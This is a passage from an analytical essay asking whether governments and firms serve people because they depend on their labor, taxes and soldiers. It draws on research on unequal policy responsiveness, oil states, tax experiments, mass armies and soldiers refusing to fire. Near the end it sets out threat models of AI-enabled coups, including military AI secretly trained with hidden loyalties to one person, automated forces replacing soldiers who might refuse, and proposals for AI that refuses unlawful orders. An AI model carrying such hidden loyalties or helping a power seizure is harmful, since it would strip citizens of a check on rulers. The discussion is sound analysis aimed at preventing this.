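In a published exchange with Enns, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”...?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman questioned how much the new result changes the political picture. He pointed out that these surveys don't measure the views of the rich. The 90th percentile was a family income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined pay of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page had argued that the affluent could stand in for the rich, because the views of the top 2% of earners resemble those of the top 10%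 much more than those of the average citizen. Enns rejects that inference, but he agreed with Gelman that influence differs between the 90th percentile and the very top.

The evidence no longer supports the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence, but it cannot establish how much influence they or billionaires have.

### The same pattern in Europe

Many American scholars blame unequal responsiveness on private campaign money. Germany is a good place to test this explanation because its parties rely mostly on public funds and membership fees. Its six main parties together spent roughly $200 million on the 2013 election, while Hillary Clinton alone spent $1.2 billion in 2016. Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer (2018), in *Government of the People, by the Elite, for the Rich*, collected German survey answers on 842 policy proposals from 1980 to 2013 and checked which proposals the government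 enacted.

Elsässer and colleagues found that German policy was clearly associated with the opinions of people with high incomes, but had no association, or a negative one, with the opinions of the poor. Private campaign money therefore can't fully explain unequal responsiveness. But they modeled their study on Gilens's, so they may have had the same difficulty separating groups whose opinions move together.

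Studies that cover more countries tend to find smaller gaps between rich and poor. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024) examined about 3,000 proposals in thirty countries over almost forty years and found that policy matched the preferences of the rich slightly more often than those of the poor. A summary of a systematic review by WEALTHPOL, *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?*, reports similar patterns in the United States and Europe, but with results that vary by type of issue, party and statistical model.

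### Trust and the state of democracy

Many citizens of rich democracies think their governments serve them badly. In a 2023 survey of 30 countries by the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, 39% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 44% had little or none. Of those who felt they had a say in what the government did, 69% trusted it, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none. In September 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, down from 73% in 1958.

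Trust is an imperfect measure of how well a government serves people. It depends on what they expect and on whether their party is in power, and people under a dictatorship may be afraid to answer surveys honestly.

Autocratic governments need their people too, but that has not given those people a free choice of government. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research center that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, with about 72% of the world's people living in the autocracies.

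### Why a firm may harm the customers it needs

A firm that needs customers seems to have a strong reason to keep them alive. This reason was weaker for cigarette makers, because when smoking kills people, it is usually after they have bought cigarettes for decades.

Suppose a tobacco company makes a profit of $365 a year from a man who starts smoking at 18 and dies from it at 68, ten years early. If the company discounts future profits at 7% a year, his fifty years of smoking are worth about $5,040 to it when he starts. The ten years of profit it loses through his early death are worth about $87, less than 2% as much. The company can also replace him by recruiting another young smoker.

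Smokers could have protected themselves by refusing to buy cigarettes, but nicotine makes quitting painful, and the companies worked to hide the reasons to quit. In 1954, after research linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette makers cast doubt on the link in a statement published in hundreds of newspapers. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the major companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine.

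Governments had no clear financial reason to step in either. In 2001, consultants working for Philip Morris calculated that smoking had brought the Czech government a net gain of about $147 million in 1999. Most of the benefit came from tobacco taxes, and some from pensions and care the state did not have to provide to people who died early. The company apologized after a public outcry. The study suggests that a treasury's need for taxpayers gives it little reason to save people who are about to retire.

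The share of US adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023. Public health research, taxes, warnings, smoking bans and lawsuits contributed to the decline. These were mostly forms of explicit alignment, and they worked against the incentives created by the industry's dependence on smokers.

In his conversation with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud agreed that addictive products are a good example of harmful incentives that AI could pursue more effectively than people do. He added that AI advisers could help people see such harm and organize against it, and said it was unclear which effect would be stronger.

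### Weak protection or unequal shares

If institutions serve many people poorly even while depending on their participation, participation may be a weak safeguard. In that case, losing it would harm people less than Kulveit and colleagues fear, and other things, such as law and conscience, must explain much of how well people live now. Alternatively, participation may protect people well but be shared too unequally, so that those with scarce skills, money or connections get most of the benefit. Losing it would then do serious harm, and sharing it more equally would help people now.

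Researchers could separate these explanations by studying events that change how much an institution needs one group but change little else. For example, a new machine might halve the demand for miners in some districts while the miners keep their votes, savings and organizations. If policy then moves away from what the miners want, their work had been protecting them. If policy stays the same for many years, their work had probably given them little protection. Another test would be a reform that raised the poor's participation to the level of the affluent. If policy still followed the affluent, unequal participation of that kind could not be the reason.

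Voting in Europe offers a partial test. Lindqvist, Persson and colleagues (2025), in *Poor choices?*, studied nearly 300,000 people in 32 countries over 197 election periods. People with high incomes were more likely to vote, chose parties closer to their own views and more often saw those parties enter government. Policy also matched their preferences better, but these advantages did not explain why. Equal turnout alone would therefore probably not close the gap. Inequality in money or personal contact with politicians might still account for it.

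*The economic and cultural dimensions of unequal policy representation* (2025), which covers 43 countries, reports that policy favors the educated over the less educated more strongly and consistently than it favors the rich over the poor. This could be because economies depend more on educated workers, which would fit the unequal-shares explanation. But the bias is toward cosmopolitan social and cultural policy, which employers' need for skill does not obviously explain. Most politicians are graduates and may simply share other graduates' views.

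Tobacco fits the weak-safeguard explanation better. Cigarette companies depended on rich and poor smokers alike, and a more equal distribution of spending power would not have given them a reason to make a less deadly product.

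## Taxes and the state's need for earning citizens

A government has good financial reason to look after people who are still earning, though it may gain little revenue by saving those who are about to retire. Earners can also reduce tax revenue by hiding income, moving away, working less or refusing to pay, and stopping them costs money. A ruler may therefore raise more revenue by offering something in return, such as protection, courts, roads or a say in how the money is spent.

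The sociologist Charles Tilly made this bargain central to his account of European history in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Wars became too expensive for kings to fund from their own lands, so they had to raise money from their subjects. Where trade flourished, merchants held much of the wealth and could move or conceal it, so rulers had to negotiate with them. Rulers in places with little trade, such as Russia, relied more on force and on landlords. In Tilly's account, rulers made concessions to fight wars, not because they wanted to share power, and representative institutions grew out of those concessions.

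In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi explained why consent can be cheaper than force. She called most tax payment "quasi-voluntary" because people choose to pay but know that the state punishes the evaders it catches. They are more willing to pay if they trust the ruler to keep his promises and expect their neighbors to pay too. Suppose a king demands 20 coins from each of 1,000 merchants. If he relies on force, 60% pay and collection costs 4,000 coins, which leaves him 8,000. If he grants the merchants an assembly, 90% pay and collection costs only 1,000, which leaves him 17,000. He could spend 5,000 on whatever the assembly wants and still be better off.

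This bargain favors people whose wealth is hard to seize. The political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Donald Lien showed in a 1985 model that a government has most reason to please the owners of mobile assets, who can move them elsewhere. A peasant with a visible field and nowhere to go might pay heavily and get nothing in return. Some historians doubt that bargaining created parliaments at all. Deborah Boucoyannis argues that England's Parliament became established because its kings were strong enough to make the nobles attend and pay.

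### The intelligence curse

In April 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this reasoning to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They start from rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work. Countries rich in natural resources often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine think one cause is that a government with oil money gains little by educating its people or helping them earn more.

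They expect states and companies that live on AI income to behave like states that live on oil income. In their view, powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten those organizations' power. If AI did the work, people would bring in little money. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would no longer get a return on paying for schools. This resource curse could also be stronger than oil's, because oil runs out and oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

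Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and they would take a rise in the corporate share toward those levels as a sign of the intelligence curse. But few governments serve their people better than Norway's, so this measure could mislead.

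Revenue could shift in this way while most people were still doing well. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that automation that lowers labor's share of income would raise average wages in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. But they warn that such automation could bring political dangers like those of the resource curse if workers own little of the capital. Voters might see no reason to object while their pay was rising.

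One reader of the essays rejected the usual account of the resource curse because Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to show what good institutions can do. The same reader argued that AI able to run a whole economy could also build weapons and escape human control, which would make lost jobs a minor worry. Drago and Laine answered that people could lose their place in the economy even if that catastrophe never came, and that both problems need work.

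Another reader thought that economic pressure acts slowly and that AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying would do more harm sooner. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier once people no longer matter to the economy. This is plausible, but it makes lost tax revenue only one of several things that weaken people's position. The doubt about the resource curse is the easiest to examine, because political scientists have argued over it for 25 years.

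### Oil and democracy

The political scientist Michael Ross provided the best-known statistical evidence in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. In a 2004 study, he found that countries tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to government spending, but not when higher taxes paid for better services. This suggests that people demand a say when they feel they get too little for their taxes, and a government with oil money can provide generous services while taxing them lightly.

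Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia was undemocratic before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with Denmark would attribute to oil a difference that existed before the oil industry. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using records that began as early as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in many versions of the analysis countries became more democratic.

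Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record combines two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalized the industry or took a far larger share. When Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, they found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy only after that.

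This result fits the tax argument well, because oil can free a ruler from taxpayers only if the money reaches the ruler. But it is weaker evidence than a result predicted in advance. The later period is also short, and many of the oil-rich autocracies are in the Middle East, where other things may have kept rulers in power.

The finding also concerns autocracies that stayed autocratic, whereas part of the fear about AI is that democracies will decay. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. The evidence from oil therefore supports the forecast better for autocracies than for established democracies.

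### Norway

Norway had an elected parliament from 1814, and men and women could vote by 1913, more than fifty years before drillers found the Ekofisk oil field in 1969. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, says the country also already had working courts, an active press and officials who were rarely corrupt. He doubts that countries without these advantages could easily copy its success.

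Norway's government took a large share of the oil profits and put the money into a public fund. When Drago and Laine wrote, the fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. A budget rule limits what politicians can spend from the fund to roughly its expected return. They have mostly kept to this rule for 25 years, although voters might have rewarded them for spending more.

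Norway shows that a democracy can receive a huge oil windfall and share it, but not what would happen if the state stopped needing taxpayers. Norwegians still pay high taxes on their wages and purchases, most adults work, and about 70% of government revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norway's success is therefore compatible even with the claim that institutions serve people only because they need them.

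### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf come closer to doing without taxes on their citizens' earnings. Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates do not tax their citizens' wages, and foreigners do most of the private-sector work. Yet these states give their citizens free schooling and health care, and many citizens have well-paid government jobs. This counts against the view that rulers provide only for people whose taxes or labor they need.

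Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists whom Drago and Laine discuss, think that oil-rich rulers share oil money when they fear revolt. They compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year and a single autocrat who ruled for decades. In Oman, where the sultan came to power during a rebellion, deaths in childhood fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per 1,000.

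If Eibl and Hertog are right, Omanis benefited because they could harm the ruler rather than because he needed their taxes. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can return to repression once the danger has passed, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless.

Welfare of this kind usually comes without much political power, but Kuwait is a partial exception. Its citizens paid almost no tax, yet from 1963 they elected a parliament that could block laws and question ministers. Emirs suspended it in 1976 and 1986 and later restored it. In May 2024 the emir suspended it again, for up to four years. Kuwait's history shows that representation can exist for decades without taxation, but also that such a parliament is vulnerable to suspension, since the emir did not have to worry that citizens would protest by withholding taxes.

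Migrants make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and both economies depend on them. But under the kafala sponsorship system, a migrant's right to stay depended on one employer, who could often prevent a move to another job. Many workers arrive in debt to recruiters, and those who strike risk deportation. Qatar and some of its neighbors have loosened the rules, but migrants still have few political rights and little prospect of citizenship.

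The Gulf economies need migrants as a group but can replace almost any one of them, because millions of people in South Asia and Africa would take the same job. Most migrants come because the work pays better than work at home, so the need for labor benefits them. But it has not brought them the security or public services given to citizens, who contribute much less to the economy. Citizens are harder to expel and more dangerous to anger. Rulers also need them in armies and ministries, so the Gulf does not show how a state would treat citizens it did not need at all.

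### A tax campaign in Kananga

Countries differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of taxation, but experiments can isolate it on a smaller scale. The largest experiment took place in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015 the national government split up the surrounding province, which lost its diamond-rich territory and, according to its finance minister, 40% of its revenue. The provincial government turned to a property tax it had hardly ever tried to collect.

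For *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Weigel worked with the government to randomly choose which neighborhoods it would tax first, and compared results across 356 neighborhoods. Collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on each house and asked the owner to pay. Most owners owed about $2 a year, roughly what a typical household earns in a day. In the taxed neighborhoods, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere.

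The government then held public meetings about taxes and spending, and residents could leave anonymous evaluations of its work in a box downtown. In the untaxed neighborhoods, about 16% of the people surveyed attended a meeting or left an evaluation. The tax campaign raised this figure by 5 percentage points. The average participant gave up about a day's household income in fares and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that the effect was fading.

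Most of what people said at the meetings fits Levi's idea of a bargain. They wanted public works or more say in government before they would pay. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" But some of the people who took part had already paid and could no longer refuse that year's tax. Weigel found that the campaign had also convinced residents that the government had more money and was wasting less of it, which may have made the government seem worth lobbying.

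### Why paying makes people less tolerant

People may also demand more because losing their own money feels worse than missing out on somebody else's. Suppose a government has 20 coins to spend on each citizen and officials steal 8 of them. If the money came from oil, the citizen gains 12 coins instead of 20. If it came from a tax of 20, the citizen gets back only 12 and is 8 coins worse off than before the tax. Psychologists have found that losses usually hurt more than equal gains please. If they hurt twice as much, the theft lowers the untaxed citizen's satisfaction by 8 units and the taxed citizen's by 16. If the burden of protesting is equal to 10 units, only the taxed citizen protests.

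Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, tested this idea in games with 371 residents of Kampala, Uganda's capital (participant count from Innovations for Poverty Action, *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda*). One player, the leader, divided a group fund, and another, the citizen, could pay to punish the leader for keeping too much. Citizens were 12–13% more willing to punish when the fund came from a tax on their own money. Among people with the most experience of paying taxes, the increase was 30%.

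This mechanism could work even where the state collects taxes by force, because it does not require a bargain. Until 2006 Uganda jailed men who did not pay its graduated tax, and local observers told researchers that people took less interest in government after the tax was abolished. In 2012 almost $20 million in foreign aid disappeared from the prime minister's office, and Martin found no reports of protests about it. The same year, market traders in the town of Lira dumped rotting garbage outside City Hall because the market was dirty despite the fees they paid. The city soon resumed garbage collection. The contrast is suggestive, but garbage beside their stalls would anger most traders even if they paid no fees.

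Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, found smaller effects in Blora, an Indonesian district that gets most of its money from the central government and from oil and gas. She ran an exercise with 1,863 adults in 93 villages. Some paid a simulated tax and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes, while others paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. The tax made people 5 percentage points more likely to be willing to monitor the budget and 6 points more likely to send the district's leader a postcard saying they were dissatisfied. It did not make them more likely to send a postcard overall.

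Paler also told some participants how the district had really spent its money. This information raised the share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed by 44 percentage points, and it affected people in the windfall group at least as much as those who had paid the tax. In a state that no longer taxed its citizens, publishing accounts might therefore partly replace taxation as a way to prompt them to scrutinize the government, provided that people read the accounts.

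The important factor seems to be whether people regard public money as their own. In experiments in Uganda and Ghana, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues found that people who felt more ownership of it demanded more from their leaders. A state could try to create this feeling without a tax, for example by paying residents a yearly share of its oil earnings, as Alaska does. But in a survey experiment in Peruvian mining districts, Alvarado et al. (2024) found it easier to give people a sense of ownership over local taxes than over mining fees. Creating that sense was also harder where people were barely aware of the taxes they paid.

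### Whether taxed governments do better

Angrier citizens may not change what governments do. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, compared the effects of property taxes and oil royalties in Colombian towns. A town's property tax revenue rises when a national agency revalues property, and its royalties, the payments that oil-producing towns receive, rise with the world oil price. Towns do not control the timing of either. Extra property tax revenue increased school enrollment and improved water quality, with effects at least ten times as large as those of an equal increase in royalties. Royalties had almost no effect, even though the law required towns to spend them on schools, health and water.

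Higher royalties made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute the mayor and remove him from office. Protests over public services seemed to increase with property tax revenue and decrease with royalties, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Mayors could not run for re-election, so fear of losing the next election cannot directly explain why they spent tax money better. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the source of revenue matters than of why it matters.

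Castaneda found that Colombian towns also put less effort into collecting taxes when their royalties rose, as rentier state theory predicts. But Olsson and Valsecchi (2015), in *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior*, found that Indonesian local governments spent more on public services without cutting local taxes after a reform gave them more resource revenue. Every $100 of windfall raised literacy by about 2% and non-food consumption by $67.

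### From local taxes to AI profits

These studies give fairly good evidence that asking people for money makes some of them watch their government more closely, and the Colombian results suggest that public services can improve. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a national government replaced income taxes with taxes on AI profits. The experiments introduced a tax where people had paid little or nothing, while this change would remove one from people who had paid all their lives and were used to making demands of their government. People might keep making those demands for decades, or gradually stop once they no longer had a tax bill.

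The amounts also differ greatly. Kananga's property tax supplied just under 5% of the province's revenue, while personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of tax revenue in the average OECD country. A small tax can change how people feel about their government without making the government depend on them. Local governments are also overseen by higher levels of government. In Colombia, a national agency could remove a corrupt mayor, but a national government funded by AI profits might face no such outside check.

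If Martin is right that taxes make citizens watchful because they feel like losses, a government could pay everyone an income from AI profits, tax part of it back and get the same effect. But if Levi is right that taxes matter because they let citizens bargain, this tax would give citizens little power, because those who refused it would be withholding money that the government had just given them and could stop paying. Angry citizens would need votes or protest to put pressure on the government.

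The AI companies, by contrast, could threaten to move their profits or data centers abroad, much as merchants once moved their money. A government that relied on them for revenue would have good reason to give them what they wanted.

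## Soldiers, police and officials who can refuse

A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still need those citizens to fight its wars, police its streets and staff its offices. This could protect people, because a state that wants many willing soldiers may grant rights to attract them, and a government staffed by people can do only what those people are prepared to do.

### Votes in exchange for fighting

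Officers can force a conscript to march, but they can't easily tell how hard he is fighting. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) models the bargain this might produce. A ruling elite that would lose income in a defeat promises to share its wealth with citizens who fight well. Once peace returns, the elite has less reason to pay, and soldiers who expect it to break its promise won't fight hard.

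Suppose soldiers want 10 coins a year and will not fight in the next war if the payments stop. The yearly chance of a new war is 20% just after the last one and 2% after a long peace. The invented figures below show what the elite risks each year by not paying.

| Elite's loss in a defeat | Yearly risk just after a war | Yearly risk after a long peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 coins | 6 | 0.6 | No concessions |
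| 200 coins | 40 | 4 | The vote |
| 1,000 coins | 200 | 20 | Payments without the vote |

An elite that would lose 1,000 coins will keep paying even in a long peace, so soldiers can trust it. An elite that would lose 200 will pay for a few years and then stop. It can make its promise believable by giving soldiers the vote soon after the war, while breaking it is still dangerous. The new voters will then keep the payments going. The model therefore predicts democracy at a moderate level of foreign threat.

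Britain mobilized 6.2 million men in the First World War, and in 1918 Parliament raised the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million. Ticchi and Vindigni think the sea made defeat less damaging for Britain, so the threat it faced was moderate. Prussia had no natural borders and faced a much greater threat. Prussia abolished serfdom and introduced general conscription after Napoleon defeated it in 1806, and in the 1880s Bismarck's Germany set up the world's most comprehensive social insurance. But Prussia's voting system gave the rich most of the power until 1918.

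The theory fits these cases partly because the size of each threat was judged after the outcome was known. It fits other cases badly. Its supporting list of countries that adopted universal suffrage around the First World War includes Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which were all neutral. Fear of revolution may explain more. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) found stronger evidence for it than for war.

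Many states have also conscripted their people without giving them power. Russia freed its serfs and adopted mass conscription after losing the Crimean War, but the tsar remained an autocrat. The Soviet Union mobilized more than 30 million people during the Second World War and never allowed them a free election. Soviet soldiers risked execution if they retreated, and they had their own reasons to fight an invader who was murdering civilians. When soldiers are defending their families, a ruler has little need to offer them anything in return for their effort.

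### Who paid for mass war

Mass mobilization for war may have raised taxes on the rich more reliably than extending the vote did. In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) compared top income tax rates in 20 countries over two centuries. Mass mobilization was associated with an increase of 15 to 17 percentage points in the top rate, while extending the vote to all men had no clear effect. In Britain, someone with an income of £10,000 paid 8% in taxes in 1913 and 42.5% in 1918, while the share for someone with £100 rose from 5.4% to 9.9%.

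Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to ideas of fairness. If the state makes some people risk their lives, it is hard to argue that others should keep their fortunes. Canada's finance minister rejected an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, labor groups called for a "conscription of wealth", and by July the government had introduced an income tax bill.

A government that fears unwilling soldiers also has a practical reason to look fair, so this evidence can't distinguish conscience from bargaining. Service alone was probably not enough in either case. Mobilization had a larger effect in countries with competitive elections, and Dorr and Shin found in *War, inequality, and taxation* (2020) that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

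The era of mass armies was also short. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concluded that railroads made such armies possible. Earlier armies had to live largely off the land they crossed, so a force of millions would have starved. France had 800,000 soldiers in 1812, under 3% of its population, and more than six times as many in 1918, over 15%.

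Missiles and other precision weapons later made huge armies less useful, although the evidence is weaker. In an earlier version of the study, Onorato and colleagues found that great powers mobilized a smaller share of their population once they had cruise missiles, but this result disappeared when the researchers excluded the two world wars.

The decline of mass armies is a partial test of whether rights depend on military need. Top tax rates fell in the decades after the great wars, as the theory would predict. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and France stopped calling up conscripts in 2001, but neither took the vote away from people it no longer needed as soldiers. However, both still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

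### Schools for soldiers and schools for obedience

Rulers can also get willing soldiers by changing what people want. In a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that elites who needed conscripts provided public goods and also tried to make the population more alike. Schools could serve as a public good and also make people more alike.

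Voters' demands can't explain most of the growth of primary schooling. Paglayan (2021), in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education*, used data on 109 countries and found that, on average, central governments began to regulate primary schools about a century before their countries became democratic. In three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, most children already had access to a primary school by then.

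Aghion, Persson and Rouzet think many of these governments wanted stronger armies. In *Education and Military Rivalry* (2012), they found that primary enrollment rose when countries faced military rivals. The result held when they also used conflicts between a country's neighbors and third countries, to check that schooling was not itself causing the rivalries. In 1863 about a fifth of the French population could not speak French properly. After Prussia defeated France in 1870, French governments made primary school free and compulsory, with lessons meant to teach a common language and love of country. The 2012 paper treats rivalry as a cause of schooling, but the 2018 journal version describes the findings more cautiously as associations.

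Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, argues instead that elites built schools after violent uprisings because they wanted children to grow up obedient. In 40 European and Latin American countries, civil war raised primary enrollment by about 11 percentage points in the long run, from 20% before the war. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government concentrated new schools in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan considered whether these schools were a concession to the rebels, but politicians at the time argued for improving the morals of the poor to prevent another war.

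Paglayan's account also challenges Duvenaud's example of eighteenth-century Prussia, in which competition between armies forced the elite to educate its people. Frederick II made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, at the end of the Seven Years' War, but he had approved similar plans in 1754, before the war began. Like the historian James Melton, Paglayan traces Frederick's interest in schooling to peasant revolts. The king wanted country children to learn enough religion and morals that they would "neither steal nor murder", but not so much that they would leave for the cities. The dates don't rule out a military motive, since Prussia had already fought two wars over Silesia in the 1740s. Paglayan also accepts that military rivalry helps to explain school reform in nineteenth-century Europe.

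Kulveit and colleagues describe universal schooling as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens. They cite Paglayan's 2022 article, which supports them only in part. The rulers she describes did depend on people, because people could rebel. But they responded by making people easier to govern, which is nearly the opposite of making the state do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues also say that states needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, a claim for which Aghion and colleagues would have been a better source.

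Schools built to teach obedience may still have helped their pupils, who could use their ability to read for other purposes. Not all public schools were built to teach obedience. A review of Paglayan's book *Raised to Obey* in Education Next (2025) treats the United States as an exception because its public schools developed in a democracy.

### When troops refuse to fire

According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government's need for soldiers and police limits what it can do, even if it grants no rights. If it harms the people its forces come from, those forces may overthrow it or let others do so. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders.

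In March 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, obeyed an order to fire on demonstrators and killed dozens. They talked in their barracks that night, and the next morning they refused to go out against the crowds again. They killed their commander and persuaded soldiers from nearby regiments to join them. The tsar abdicated three days later.

In Beijing in 1989, refusals did not stop the army. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, would not lead it against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him, and a court-martial later sent him to prison for five years. Crowds blocked the first troops who tried to enter the city in May, and many soldiers talked with the protesters. But in early June, the 38th and other units shot their way to the square, killing hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

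A soldier who refuses alone can expect punishment, but a whole garrison may be too large to punish. The Petrograd soldiers lived together in the city and could see other regiments joining them. China's leaders brought in units from several regions, so no single commander could decide the outcome. Other rulers have reduced the risk of refusal by hiring outsiders, as Bahrain did with police from Pakistan. Refusal therefore protects people best when the forces have ties to the crowd and can act together, and it is one reason some nonviolent uprisings succeed.

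Officials can refuse too. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson and his deputy both resigned rather than do it. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor. Nixon left office ten months later.

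Human discretion can also hurt people. Registrars in the American South used their discretion in grading literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Replacing the registrars with a system that followed the law exactly would have helped those citizens, at least where the law was fair.

### What governments have automated

Kulveit and colleagues expect rulers to find AI staff attractive because machines under their control would not take bribes, build their own followings or challenge orders on grounds of conscience. Even simple software can reduce a government's need for cooperation from its staff, as Australia's "Robodebt" program showed. From 2016, the program used averaged income figures to decide that welfare recipients owed money, with much less checking by staff than before. It unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people. Some employees objected, but the software could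 keep issuing demands without their agreement.

Armies have automated individual tasks more than whole forces. In July 2025, Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade reported that it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. People operated those machines remotely, and Ukraine still had about 880,000 people in its armed forces that year. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every shot.

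Police and administrative work has changed less dramatically. Some American police departments use AI to draft reports from body-camera audio, and in October 2025 California passed a law requiring departments to disclose this. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister named an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement and said it would make government contracts free of corruption.

A ruler could escape the limits that soldiers impose without automating everything. If 10,000 armed machines could hold a capital city, it would matter much less whether 100,000 soldiers refused to leave their barracks. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the most likely course is a slow weakening of people's ties to the state until much of the military is automated, followed by a coup or another sudden seizure of power.

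### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

Machines that replace soldiers could perhaps refuse orders too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to take illegal actions, even when the people they work for order them to. They call agents that would obey such orders "AI henchmen" and are especially worried about governments using them.

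Some companies have written similar rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, observes that people who seized power in the past needed the help of many soldiers and officials. It asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ruled out using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance.

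The main objection is that whoever trains an AI system can change what it refuses. Family, religion and friends help form a conscript's conscience before he joins the army, and a ruler who wants to change the consciences of thousands of soldiers has to work on each soldier separately. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so a single update could stop all of them from refusing. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-purpose models, and the company says some of its specialized models do not fully fit it.

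Governments can also choose another supplier when one refuses. In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same day and said it contained similar limits.

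A ruler who controls the legislature and courts can also get around a rule against unlawful orders by making the orders lawful. Developers could tell AI systems to judge whether an order is legitimate as well as legal. But an army of machines that made such judgments might disobey an elected government too, and few states would want to buy it.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar add that someone could secretly train military AI systems to be loyal to one person. They recommend that outsiders inspect these systems for hidden loyalties and that governments use systems from several developers, so that no single group controls them all. These measures would make tampering harder, but they would leave the power to refuse with a few hundred engineers, inspectors and judges, whom a ruler could replace much more easily than an army.

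## Labor's share of income and whose views governments follow

Far more people work for a living than serve as soldiers or officials, so if institutions stopped needing workers, the loss would affect almost everyone. The labor share, the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, has fallen to its lowest level on record in the United States. If governments look after people because the economy needs their work, this decline could be an early sign that workers are losing political influence, but only if the labor share measures how much the economy needs them.

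### How statisticians calculate the share

Suppose a bakery earns $100,000 a year after paying for flour and electricity. It pays its staff $45,000, or $30 an hour, and the owner keeps $55,000. The owner bakes for 500 hours a year, so part of that $55,000 is pay for work. If only the staff's pay counts as labor income, the labor share is 45%. If the owner's work is also worth $30 an hour, counting it adds $15,000 and raises the share to 60%.

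The US government makes the same assumption about self-employed people in its main series, published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of the country's output, and leaves out government, nonprofit organizations and households.

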